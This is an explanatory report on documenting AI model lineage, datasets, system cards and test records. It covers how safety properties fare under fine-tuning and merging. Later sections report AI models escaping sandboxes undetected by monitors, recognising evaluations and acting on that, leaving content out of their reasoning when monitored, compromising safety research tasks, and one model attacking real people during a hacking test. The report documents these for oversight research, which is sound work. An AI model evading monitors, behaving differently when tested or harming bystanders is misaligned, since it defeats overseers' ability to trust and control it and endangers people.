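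| Format | What it captures best | What it leaves out or makes optional |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Reasons for decisions, treatment of collectors, consent | Links that software can follow, hashes |
| Croissant | Files, hashes, links between datasets | Reasons; provenance is optional |
| Data & Trust Alliance | Geography, consent papers, permitted business use | The structure of individual files, the reasons behind processing choices |

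A developer could reasonably use all three for the same dataset. The maker of dataset T, for example, would explain the 70 kg rule in the datasheet, link the cleaned file to the raw one in Croissant, and use the Alliance's fields to show that the patients' data may not leave the country.

### How often licence labels are wrong

A metadata field is useful only if people fill it in correctly, and licence fields are often blank or wrong. MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI* describes how the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning experts, traced text datasets back to their original sources, creators and licence conditions. The audit covered 1,858 datasets in 44 collections that developers use for fine-tuning. The auditors then compared their findings with the labels on popular hosting sites. More than 70% of datasets there had no licence listed, and more than half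 of the listed licences were wrong. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences examined were in a different category from the one the auditors found, often because the label was too permissive.

Those figures describe the sites as they were in 2023 and 2024. People still cite the 70% figure in late 2026, apparently because nobody has repeated the count.

A dataset's licence label can be accurate and still mislead, because the source content may carry restrictions that the label omits. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended the group's earlier audit to speech and video, covering nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. Somebody who checks only the final dataset's licence will miss most of these restrictions. As with model licences, the remedy is to trace the data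 back to its original sources.

Permission also changes over time. MIT Media Lab reports that the Initiative found a large drop in the web content open to AI data collectors. In C4, a widely used collection of web text, new restrictions closed off 28% of the most actively maintained sources within about a year. A developer who copied a news site in 2022 may have had permission that was gone by 2024, so the record needs the collection date as well as the web address.

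*Economies of Open Intelligence* found that in 2025, models released as weights alone overtook models released with their training data for the first time.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a hard case for data records because nobody established that it contained illegal images until after developers had trained on it. LAION, a German non-profit, published only the images' web addresses and captions, along with an automatic score for how likely each image was to be unsafe. Developers had to download the images from those addresses. Researchers at Stanford used the scores to select suspect images, then checked them against databases of known abuse images.

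Somebody who had fine-tuned an image generator from Stable Diffusion 1.5 could learn within minutes that the problem might affect them, if their records named that parent and the parent's records named LAION-5B. They still wouldn't know whether the parent had actually trained on any of the 1,008 images. Its makers used only filtered subsets of the links. Web pages also disappear, so two developers who download from the same list a year apart end up with different pictures. To find out, they would need a list of the items that survived downloading and filtering, with a hash for each one. Gebru and colleagues' question about outside resources is therefore more important than it looks, because the contents of a dataset made of links can change.

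Even a perfect list would not have repaired any models. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version the following August, with 2,236 links removed. This stopped later developers from downloading those images through LAION's list but did not change existing weights. The makers of affected models could withdraw them or retrain from scratch, which is expensive. Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted its Hugging Face page in August 2024, but other users re-uploaded their copies of the model. A lineage record would have helped a hub find the copies and descendants, but someone would still have had to decide which ones to take down.

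Outsiders found the images in LAION-5B because LAION had published its list, so the discovery does not show that the dataset was unusually badly documented. A company that collected billions of pictures from the same web without publishing a list probably gathered some of the same material, but outsiders could not check. The lack of reported problems with a secret dataset is therefore very weak evidence that it contains none of it.

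Publishers often don't know what is in their own data. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked passwords and keys, scanned all 7.6 petabytes of public datasets on Hugging Face. It found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). If a datasheet had asked the publishers whether their data contained confidential information, most would presumably have answered "no" in good faith. An entry about a dataset's contents should therefore list the searches run on it, with their dates, and leave room for others to add later findings.

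### What synthetic data adds

When a model writes the training data, the record needs to include the model's exact version, the prompts, and the filters. The version matters because companies update hosted models without changing their names. The prompts matter because they can shape the data invisibly, as the instruction to love owls did in the subliminal learning experiment.

Croissant can hold some of this already. One example in the specification attributes a column of labels to "SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2".

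A Danish project gives a better idea of how tangled the history can get. Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mimir*, describe a language model with 1.78 billion parameters (individual weights), which they trained from scratch on English and Danish data. They had Google's Gemma 4 31B write new examples and then, in a separate call, judge whether each was good enough. They also used it to repair OpenHermes, an existing collection of about a million conversations:

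| Decision | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 460,695 | 46.0% |
| Kept with a rewritten answer | 457,400 | 45.7% |
| Discarded | 83,456 | 8.3% |

Gemma rewrote an answer in about half of the 918,095 conversations that survived. The other half is also mostly machine-written, since the maker of OpenHermes describes the dataset as mostly the output of OpenAI's GPT-4. A complete record would therefore list Gemma and GPT-4 as well as OpenHermes.

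Schneider-Kamp and colleagues kept evidence for the decision on every row, which is more than most developers do. The record also shows that Gemma both wrote and approved the repairs, so errors typical of that model may have gone undetected.

Other parts of the corpus are synthetic in a much weaker sense. For some exercises, the pipeline shuffled the paragraphs of an openly licensed document and Mimir had to restore their order. The correct answers had to appear word for word in the source. A single "synthetic" label would group these exercises with answers that Gemma invented, although a teacher's hidden traits seem much less likely to pass through text that people wrote.

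### Apache Sourcelume

Mimir's corpus was also the first real test for Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project for recording the origins of training data. *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026) describes it as a layer on top of existing dataset formats that lets a maker sign the metadata and publish it in a registry.

*Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes two kinds of record in Sourcelume. A dataset record gives the dataset's origin, who has handled it and its licence. A model record lists the records of the datasets the model was trained on, with the number of tokens from each and its share of the total. The model's maker also marks the list as complete, partial or undisclosed.

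These records have so far been tried at small scale. Nierbeck and Goodyear tested the dataset record on the corpus for the first version of Mimir, which has 161 datasets and 70.5 billion tokens per epoch (one pass through the data). They demonstrated the model record on a model they call tiny. In 2025, Alibaba reported a corpus of about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, roughly 500 times the size of Mimir's.

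The test was also limited, because the entries came from the tables in Mimir's own technical report. It is good evidence that the format can describe a real corpus, but it did not independently check the licences or token counts. Nierbeck and Goodyear say that Sourcelume does not decide whether anyone's licensing claims are true, so an entry with a valid signature can still give the wrong licence. According to MyChesCo's *Apache Projects Advance as AI, Streaming Demands Grow*, Goodyear, who chairs the project, describes the signature as a way to verify "who said it and that it hasn't changed".

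A complete list of a model's training datasets covers only one step of its history. Such a list for Mimir would include OpenHermes among its 161 datasets, but need not mention the model that generated OpenHermes. Tracing the whole history requires an equally good record for each of the 161 datasets, and then for their sources.

### The case against full disclosure

Developers have several reasons for not publishing all this, and some of them are good.

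Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping the exact proportions of their training data secret, because working out which data to use and how much of each is expensive, and a competitor could copy the result for free. The argument is much less convincing as a reason not to name a public dataset that every competitor already has. A developer can publish a summary with broad categories and ranges, which is roughly the approach lawmakers in the EU and California have taken.

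Privacy is a strong reason to withhold training data, but developers can usually still describe it. A hospital should not release patients' records so that outsiders can audit a model. But Schneider-Kamp and colleagues name two Danish suppliers, DBC and Lex.dk, whose material they may not share publicly, and naming them harmed nobody. If a source's name is itself sensitive, as with a small clinic for a stigmatised illness, developers can record the type of source instead.

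Legal risk is a harder objection to disclosure to answer. *Dynaword* (2025) recounts that the makers of a leading Danish language model removed it after threats of legal action, and that another group never released a large corpus called the Nordic Pile, presumably because of copyright. Publishing a list of sources shows potential claimants what they could sue over, so staying silent may well be sensible for a single company. But people further down the chain, such as the hospital, then take on a legal risk they can't estimate. Only a rule that binds every developer would remove the advantage of staying silent.

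Some developers also argue that a corpus of trillions of tokens is too large to itemise. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) is a partial counterexample. It describes a collection of 983,004 public-domain books, totalling 242 billion tokens, released with bibliographic and source information about the volumes. But librarians had been cataloguing those books for generations, and the web has no such catalogue. For web data, a realistic entry would give the crawl's identifier and date, the list of sites, and the filtering code. An outsider could use these to work out much of what the corpus contained without a separate entry for every page.

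A developer that won't reveal its training data can still publish a hash of it. The hash doesn't disclose the contents, but a court or regulator that later sees the files can use it to confirm that nobody has changed them since the hash was published. *Training Provenance*, the documentation for one such tool, describes publishing a permanent proof of a dataset record without releasing any rows. The hash doesn't prove that the developer trained on those files and nothing else. Proving that would take much heavier cryptography.

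Hashing each row separately is riskier. If a row consists of a name and a diagnosis, anyone can hash a neighbour's name with a guessed diagnosis and look for a match. Adding a long secret random number to each row before hashing it prevents this.

The simplest answer to all these objections is to let developers state what they don't know or won't disclose. The template in *Data Cards* (2022), another scheme for documenting datasets, already included "Unknown" and "To be determined" among its options for how the makers collected the data. A record should keep Sourcelume's "undisclosed" separate from "unknown", because a customer can press a supplier for undisclosed information, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, but can't get information the supplier never had. A blank field could mean either of these, or that there was no data, or that somebody forgot to fill it in.

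### The data entries for Q

With invented details, the data entries behind the hospital's model Q might look like this:

| Model | Contents | Origin | Processing | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 trillion tokens of web text | Public web crawls up to June 2025; list of sites withheld | Removal of duplicates; filtering code withheld | Partial |
| F1 | 40,000 conversations between nurses and adult patients | Two clinics, 2024, with consent | Removal of names | Complete |
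| F2 | Patient records, number unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| M | No training data | Not applicable | Choice of merge coefficients using 500 test questions | Complete |
| T | 20,000 dosage questions with doctors' answers | Hospital network, 2025, under licence | Missing weights set to 70 kg | Complete |
| S | 52,000 answers written by T | T, identified by hash; prompts attached | 60,000 answers generated; 8,000 discarded by a named filter model | Complete |
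| Q | 512 passages of text | Wikipedia, 2026 | None | Complete |

The last row is there because some quantization methods run sample text through a model to decide how to round its weights. M's row includes the test questions because they influenced the merge, even though nobody trained on them.

Q's own row is accurate but almost useless by itself. If the hospital finds that Q gives children the wrong doses, it has to trace Q to S, S to the answers that T wrote, and those answers to T's row, where it will find the 70 kg rule. S's filter model probably missed the mistake, because an adult dose looks normal unless you know that the patient is four years old. The hospital would still need to test Q to confirm that the rule was the cause, since F2's data might have caused the same errors and nobody knows what was in it.

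## Model cards, system cards and the record of tests passed

The hospital can use data entries to find possible sources of Q's dosing errors. To learn whether anyone had tested for such errors, it would check the model card, where developers usually publish their test results.

### The original model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They had in mind a short document with nine sections, which T's maker might fill in like this:

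| Section | Contents | Invented entry for T |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence | Version 1.2, a fine-tuned language model |
| Intended use | Expected tasks and users; uses to avoid | Drafting answers for pharmacists, not patients |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Patient's age |
| Metrics | Measures and thresholds | Share of doses within 10% of the doctor's |
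| Evaluation data | Test data and why the developer chose it | 1,000 questions kept out of training |
| Training data | The same details where possible, otherwise a summary | 20,000 dosage questions |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | 97% overall, 40% for children under six |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to life and health | A wrong dose can kill |
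| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else users should know | No questions about newborns |

The quantitative analyses matter most here. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 test questions concern children under six, and T gets 16 of those right, along with 950 of the other 960. Its overall score is 97%, and a card with only that number wouldn't show that T is usually wrong about small children. Mitchell and colleagues gave the real example of a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its mistakes were concentrated among older men, whom it often classified as smiling when they weren't.

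"Model Cards for Model Reporting" appeared in 2019, when a typical model did one job and its developer could list the intended uses and test most of them, which nobody can do for a general-purpose language model. The paper's proposed card also had no separate entry for a parent model.

### System cards

The leading laboratories now publish system cards, which cover a model together with the safeguards and products around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. Nearly 50 are about alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Others cover weapons, hacking, harmful requests, the model's welfare and its general abilities.

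Anthropic's account of Claude's training data and process takes up less than a page. It describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It doesn't name those models, so readers can't use it to identify Claude's teacher models.

A system card also explains why the developer thought it could release the model. Anthropic judged that the 5.1 model could help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It therefore kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Cesarano and Monperrus want provenance records to include this sort of decision.

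Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but the card does include unflattering results. For example, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Readers may still miss bad results that are published. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, examined the card for an earlier generation. In that card, Anthropic reported under a reassuring headline that UK government testers had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. A lineage record should therefore copy the measurement rather than the headline.

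Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, and others required very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't use. The cards from OpenAI and Google had similar problems, but Anthropic disclosed more than either company about test questions that had leaked into its training data.

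### How complete the cards are

Most models on public hubs have nothing like a system card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from a 2022 snapshot of Hugging Face. Fewer than half the models had a card, although those that did received about 90% of downloads. Roughly three quarters of the cards had a section on training, but only about 15% had one on evaluation and 17% one on limitations. These figures describe the site in 2022, and it has grown enormously since. More recently, Laufer and colleagues found that a child model's card is about half as long as its parent's, which gives little reason to expect better documentation for models like Q.

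For large companies, the best measurement is a yearly index that scores them on 100 indicators of openness. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that the average had fallen almost back to where it began:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that companies wrote for the index |
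| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | Company reports for 7, the researchers' own searches for 6 |

IBM scored 95, the index's highest score to date, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

The trend is less clear than the average scores make it look. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies, and companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those that didn't. A company could therefore lose points without becoming more secretive, but some did become more secretive. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

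Companies were much more willing to publish test results than to explain their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the answers can get a high score without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

### What a test result has to state

A score describes what happened when somebody ran a particular file in a particular way. Before anyone relies on it, the record should contain at least these ten entries:

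| Entry | Why it matters | Invented entry for S |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint | A publisher can replace a file and keep its name | Hash of the weights |
| Quantization | Lower precision can change the answers | None; 16-bit weights |
| System prompt | These standing instructions may account for good behaviour | Full text attached |
| Safeguards | A filter may have blocked the model's bad answers | Output filter on |
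| Tools | A calculator or web search can raise a score | None |
| Elicitation effort | A half-hearted attempt can miss an ability | One attempt per request |
| Test version | Test makers add, remove and correct questions | DoseSafe 1.3, 200 requests |
| Scoring | Two testers may count the same answer differently | Two pharmacists judge the final output; up to 4 harmful answers is a pass |
| Tester | The tester may have limited access or a stake in the result | S's developer |
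| Date | Hosted models and filters change | 3 May 2026 |

Suppose the developer fills in everything except the safeguards entry and reports that S passed with one harmful answer out of 200. S might have written only that one, or it might have written 38, of which the filter caught 37. The hospital can't tell which. If it downloads the weights and runs S without the filter, the rate of harmful answers could be 0.5% or 19%, and 19% would clearly fail the same test.

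The system prompt can also affect how a model behaves. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions. A firm that builds a product on the same model and writes its own prompt may not get the same results.

Elicitation effort is the work testers put into drawing out what a model can do. They might write better prompts, give the model more time to reason, fine-tune it or try again. If a model has a 3% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A recorded failure therefore means little unless the record also gives the number of attempts.

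A test score also needs a stated denominator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether models could break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but did not read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm. That figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try. Across all episodes, about 16% (0.36 × 0.45) ended in an undetected escape, but someone worried about an agent that has already decided to escape needs the 45% figure.

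A test record should state what the tester examined and who could change the findings, as well as the tester's name. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Without this disclosure, a reader might take "reviewed by METR" to mean that METR had run its own tests.

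Developers could sign these entries or attach cryptographic evidence that a test ran as described, but the hospital would still have the same problem if the signed record had no safeguards entry.

### Testing one checkpoint and releasing another

Outside testers need time before a release, so developers often give them an unfinished model. Suppose S's developer sends a checkpoint to a testing firm on 3 May, continues fine-tuning for two weeks, and releases the result as S on 20 May. The firm tested S's parent, but if the card for S describes it as "independently tested", the hospital will believe that the firm tested the file the hospital downloaded.

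The older result is still worth keeping, but how much it is worth depends on what the firm found. If the early checkpoint could write working malware, S probably can too, and the warning should stay on S's record until somebody shows that the later training removed the ability. If the early checkpoint couldn't, S may have learned in those two weeks. Refusals can change in either direction. (Whether results carry over to models further down the line is a bigger question, but it starts here, inside a single developer's training run.)

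In the 5.1 card, Anthropic reports results from the final snapshots unless it states otherwise. Its outside testers may receive other versions, some without the training that teaches the model to refuse. Anthropic calls a version without any safeguards "helpful-only". Testing such a version reveals capabilities that refusals would hide, but the results don't show how the released model behaves.

In a test of whether models could run influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in a range that Anthropic associates with one of its higher risk tiers. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to measure further progress and used simulated people as targets. That seems fair, but converting the card into a list of passes and failures would misreport the result. A record should allow "inconclusive" as a result and name the version tested.

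For S, the record should give both hashes, the training done between them, and any tests the developer reran on the final file. If repeating everything costs too much, the developer could rerun a random sample of each test. A large gap between the old and new scores would show that the old results no longer apply. A small gap would suggest that they still hold, but only for the behaviour those tests measured.

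Sometimes readers can't tell which model a published result describes. AISI's sandbox results include a model codenamed DERWENT, which escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. 凤凰网 notes that AISI did not disclose whose model it was. The result is useful evidence of an industry-wide trend, but DERWENT's future users won't be able to find it in their model's history.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

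Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A lineage record should have one entry for the weights and another for each configuration.

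Fable and Mythos differ only slightly on some tests. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. The difference was sometimes larger in the Fable 5 generation. R&D World (2026) lists 84.3% for Fable 5 and 88.0% for Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. When a safety classifier, a program that looks for risky requests, flagged something during a Fable 5 task, the work went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's score could include work done by a different set of weights.

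Fable 5.2 has a similar arrangement. In most Claude applications, requests flagged for cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology go to Opus 5, so a test covering both subjects could involve three sets of weights. Customers who connect their own software have to configure this fallback themselves. Two testers could therefore correctly report different scores for "Fable 5.2".

Each result then needs to go with the thing it describes:

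| Result | What it describes | Who can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test | An ability of the shared weights | Anyone assessing what either product could do if its safeguards failed |
| Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science | The weights, Fable's safeguards and any fallback | Fable users with the same settings |
| Fable blocks a request about a pathogen (hypothetical) | Fable's safeguards on the test date | Fable users, until the safeguards change |

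A Fable user may never see the level of hacking ability in the first row, but somebody who stole the weights would have it.

Anthropic has sometimes tested one configuration and inferred the result for the other. It ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5's alignment would be similar because the underlying model was the same. This inference is reasonable for tendencies in the weights, such as a tendency to deceive. It is less reliable when fallback brings in a different model, and the later 5.1 card has a separate section on the effects of fallback. The record should mark Fable 5's result as inferred so nobody later counts it as a second test.

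Product names are not precise enough to identify a configuration. The 5.1 card's summary describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards", but its methods section describes it as having none. AISI's sandbox test of Mythos 5.2 used a pre-release version with the safeguards off, a configuration customers may never be able to use. Safeguards also change after release. Anthropic has updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, so any earlier test of blocked requests is out of date even if the weights are identical. It would be better to list every safeguard with its version.

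Even careful developers mislabel test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Two days later, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and changed the effort level for one of Fable's best scores from "max" to "high". Anyone who had copied the original figures would have recorded those scores under the wrong model or effort level. A record should cite the exact version of the card and ideally take the settings directly from the test run's log, so that nobody has to type them by hand.

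The product page for Fable 5.2 gives important test conditions only in the notes below a table. Most scores come from each model's highest effort setting, but Fable's score on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work, comes from a lower one. On CyScenarioBench, each laboratory's scores come from a different set of tasks, so the record should list Mythos 5.2's 76.3% and the 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber as results on two different tests with the same name.

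### When a model suspects a test

Safety tests are meant to predict what a model will do in ordinary use, but they predict less if the model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI warned that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网 reports one of the paper's findings, that in 96% of episodes in a test AISI ran before the release of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

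The 96% figure comes from a single test, and it counts every episode in which the model considered that it might be being tested, whether or not it concluded that it was. Suspicion may not have changed Mythos 5.2's behavior in any of those episodes. But the figure leaves few episodes without suspicion for comparison. If the test had 500 episodes, there would be only 20. Even if those 20 were otherwise typical and the model behaved well in all of them, a true failure rate of 14% would produce that clean result about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the test could not rule out a serious problem.

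*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic had an AI investigator with access to signals inside the audited model review transcripts from its behavioural audit. A second model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the signals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the audited model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. AISI's 96% and Anthropic's 43% can both be correct, since considering the possibility of a test is much more common than acting on it.

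cheema objects that Anthropic's card gives little idea of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. This is the right objection. A model that suspects a test might become more cautious, but it might also take a risk because it believes that nothing in the test is real.

The second possibility has already caused trouble. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even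 if the model appeared to believe it was in a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested deserves less weight, because the suspicion might be the reason for it.

A test record should therefore add:

- the share of episodes in which the model considered or concluded that it was in a test;
- how the tester detected this, whether from written reasoning, signals inside the model or questions afterwards;
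- the results for suspicious and unsuspicious episodes separately, with the number of each;
- any attempt to change the model's suspicion and measure the effect.

The detection method matters because written reasoning can be incomplete. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after it told them they were being monitored. A record that shows no suspicion might therefore come from a model that had none or from one that didn't write it down.

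Only the last item on the list provides evidence of cause and effect. Unsuspicious episodes may have easier or more realistic tasks, so comparing them with the rest can mislead. A tester could instead run the same tasks twice, once unchanged and once with the obvious signs of a test removed, and publish both failure rates. If suspicion fell from 90% to 30% and the failure rate stayed at 2%, the original pass would be much more convincing.

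### Records that software can read

System cards are written for people, so somebody has to pick the settings out of tables and footnotes. *SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in China, includes a scheme for tracking a model's provenance. The institute adapted DeepSeek-V4, a family of Chinese language models, to operations research, which covers problems such as scheduling deliveries. The scheme covers continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), deployment and evaluation, in that order. It has a registry, a way to link each stage to the next, and confidence levels.

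The project's own scores show why the links between stages matter. These are results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model the institute used, on two tests of whether a model can turn a written problem into a working optimisation program:

| Checkpoint | B4O-Feasible | B4O-ORGEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.47% | 34.26% |
| After supervised fine-tuning only | 65.93% | 48.73% |
| After continued pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning | 71.22% | 59.39% |

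The last two checkpoints had the same fine-tuning data and settings. If the record listed only the final stage, they would look like two runs of the same training process, and nobody could explain the gap of more than 10 points between them on the second test. Including deployment in the chain is also sensible, because the version a company serves to users may not be the file that came out of training.

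The Shenzhen scheme also allows retroactive registration. A confidence level on each link could help readers distinguish between entries that someone reconstructed from memory and entries that the training software recorded at the time.

One institute's registry doesn't help much when S's developer, the quantizer and the hospital all use different formats. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a shared format for test results from research papers, leaderboards and testing software. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they tested, the settings for generating answers and how they calculated the score. Where possible, it also includes the model's answer to each question, so that others can rescore it later. The designers were inspired by Croissant, a format for datasets, and consulted about 150 researchers and practitioners.

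The format could still allow the ambiguities it is meant to remove. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a related proposal for presenting such results, the format requires the name of the testing software, but the time of the test and the identifiers of the questions used are optional. It identifies a model by owner and repository, in Hugging Face's style. An owner can upload new weights to the same repository, so a record with that name and no date could describe the old weights or the new ones. Requiring a hash of the weights would fix this for models that people can download. Outsiders can't compute the hash for a hosted model like Fable, so the best they can do is record the version name, the settings and the exact time.

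## Whether a parent's safety properties pass to its descendants

Testing a model from scratch is expensive, so it is tempting to rely on tests of its ancestors. The hospital might trust Q to refuse requests about self-harm because F1 refused them. The argument runs as follows:

1. F1 passed a test of its refusals.
2. Q descends from F1 through merging, fine-tuning and quantization.
3. Those operations preserve refusals.
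4. So Q refuses too.

A good test record supports the claim that a parent model has a safety property, and a lineage record supports the claim that another model descends from it. Only experiments can support the further claim that the property survives merging, fine-tuning or quantization.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data are harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often this happens. They made 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, training an adapter on 1,600 examples in 120 cases and retraining all the weights in the other 18. Three of their five datasets contained instructions with answers, covering everyday tasks and programming.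 The other two contained school maths problems and medical exam questions.

The researchers then gave each model 288 harmful requests and counted how many it helped with. This share rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 fine-tunes. Two of the models show the pattern clearly:

| Model | Original | Adapter, maths or medical questions | Adapter, instructions | All weights, instructions |
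|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% | 34.0–59.0% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 1.4–3.8% | 23.3–33.7% | 40.6–70.8% |

The original Llama refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, it started planning the robbery, although nothing in Alpaca suggests that robbing banks is acceptable.

F1's maker trained it on conversations between nurses and patients. These are medical, but their format is probably closer to the instruction collections than to exam questions, so the good results for medical exams are weak evidence about F1.

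Knowing the complete fine-tuning recipe isn't enough to predict whether a descendant will keep its parent's safety properties. When Cao and colleagues repeated a fine-tune with only the random seed changed, the share of harmful requests the model helped with differed by up to 26 percentage points. In four of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs crossed the 10-point threshold and others didn't. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also weaken safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that the damage sometimes reaches its maximum after as few as 100 examples.

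To see what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues also fitted a probe to each original model and applied it to the fine-tunes. The probe is a simple formula that uses a model's internal numbers to predict whether a request is harmful. At the end of the request, it classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every fine-tune, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last point before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in models whose refusals had weakened. These models apparently still represent harmfulness internally but are less likely to refuse harmful requests. Asking a model to label harmful requests may therefore be a poor substitute for testing whether it refuses them.

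Adapters can give a false sense of security because they leave the parent's file unchanged. B's hash still matches after somebody adds an adapter, and B's test results still hold for B alone. But the hospital would be running B and the adapter together, and most of the weakened models in this experiment were such pairs. The one advantage is that removing the adapter restores the parent's behaviour, unless somebody has merged the adapter into the weights.

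### Merging

Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can produce an unsafe model. A merge can also lose safety properties when both parents were trained for benign purposes. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, one to grade medical prompts on a four-point scale of harmfulness and the other to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They merged the two in equal proportions using four common methods.

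| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harm graded correctly | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7% | 0.3% | 92.9% |
| Grading fine-tune | 0.8% | 77.0% | 100.0% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 88.0% | 0.8% | 73.8% |
| The four merges | 81.1–85.3% | 0.6–12.9% | 72.9–81.0% |

All four merges lost nearly all of the grading ability and scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. They also inherited much of the refusal model's reluctance to answer harmless requests. Testing only refusals would have made the merges look successful.

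Choudhary and colleagues attribute this mainly to the size of the weight changes. Refusal training had altered the weights of each layer four to five times as much as grading training, so merging the models in equal proportions gave the refusal model far more influence. They then cut the refusal training data from 262,000 examples to 9,000, the same number as for grading, and merged again. With one merging method, DARE-TIES, the merged model refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 77.0% for its refusal parent. Grading performance recovered only to 20.0%.

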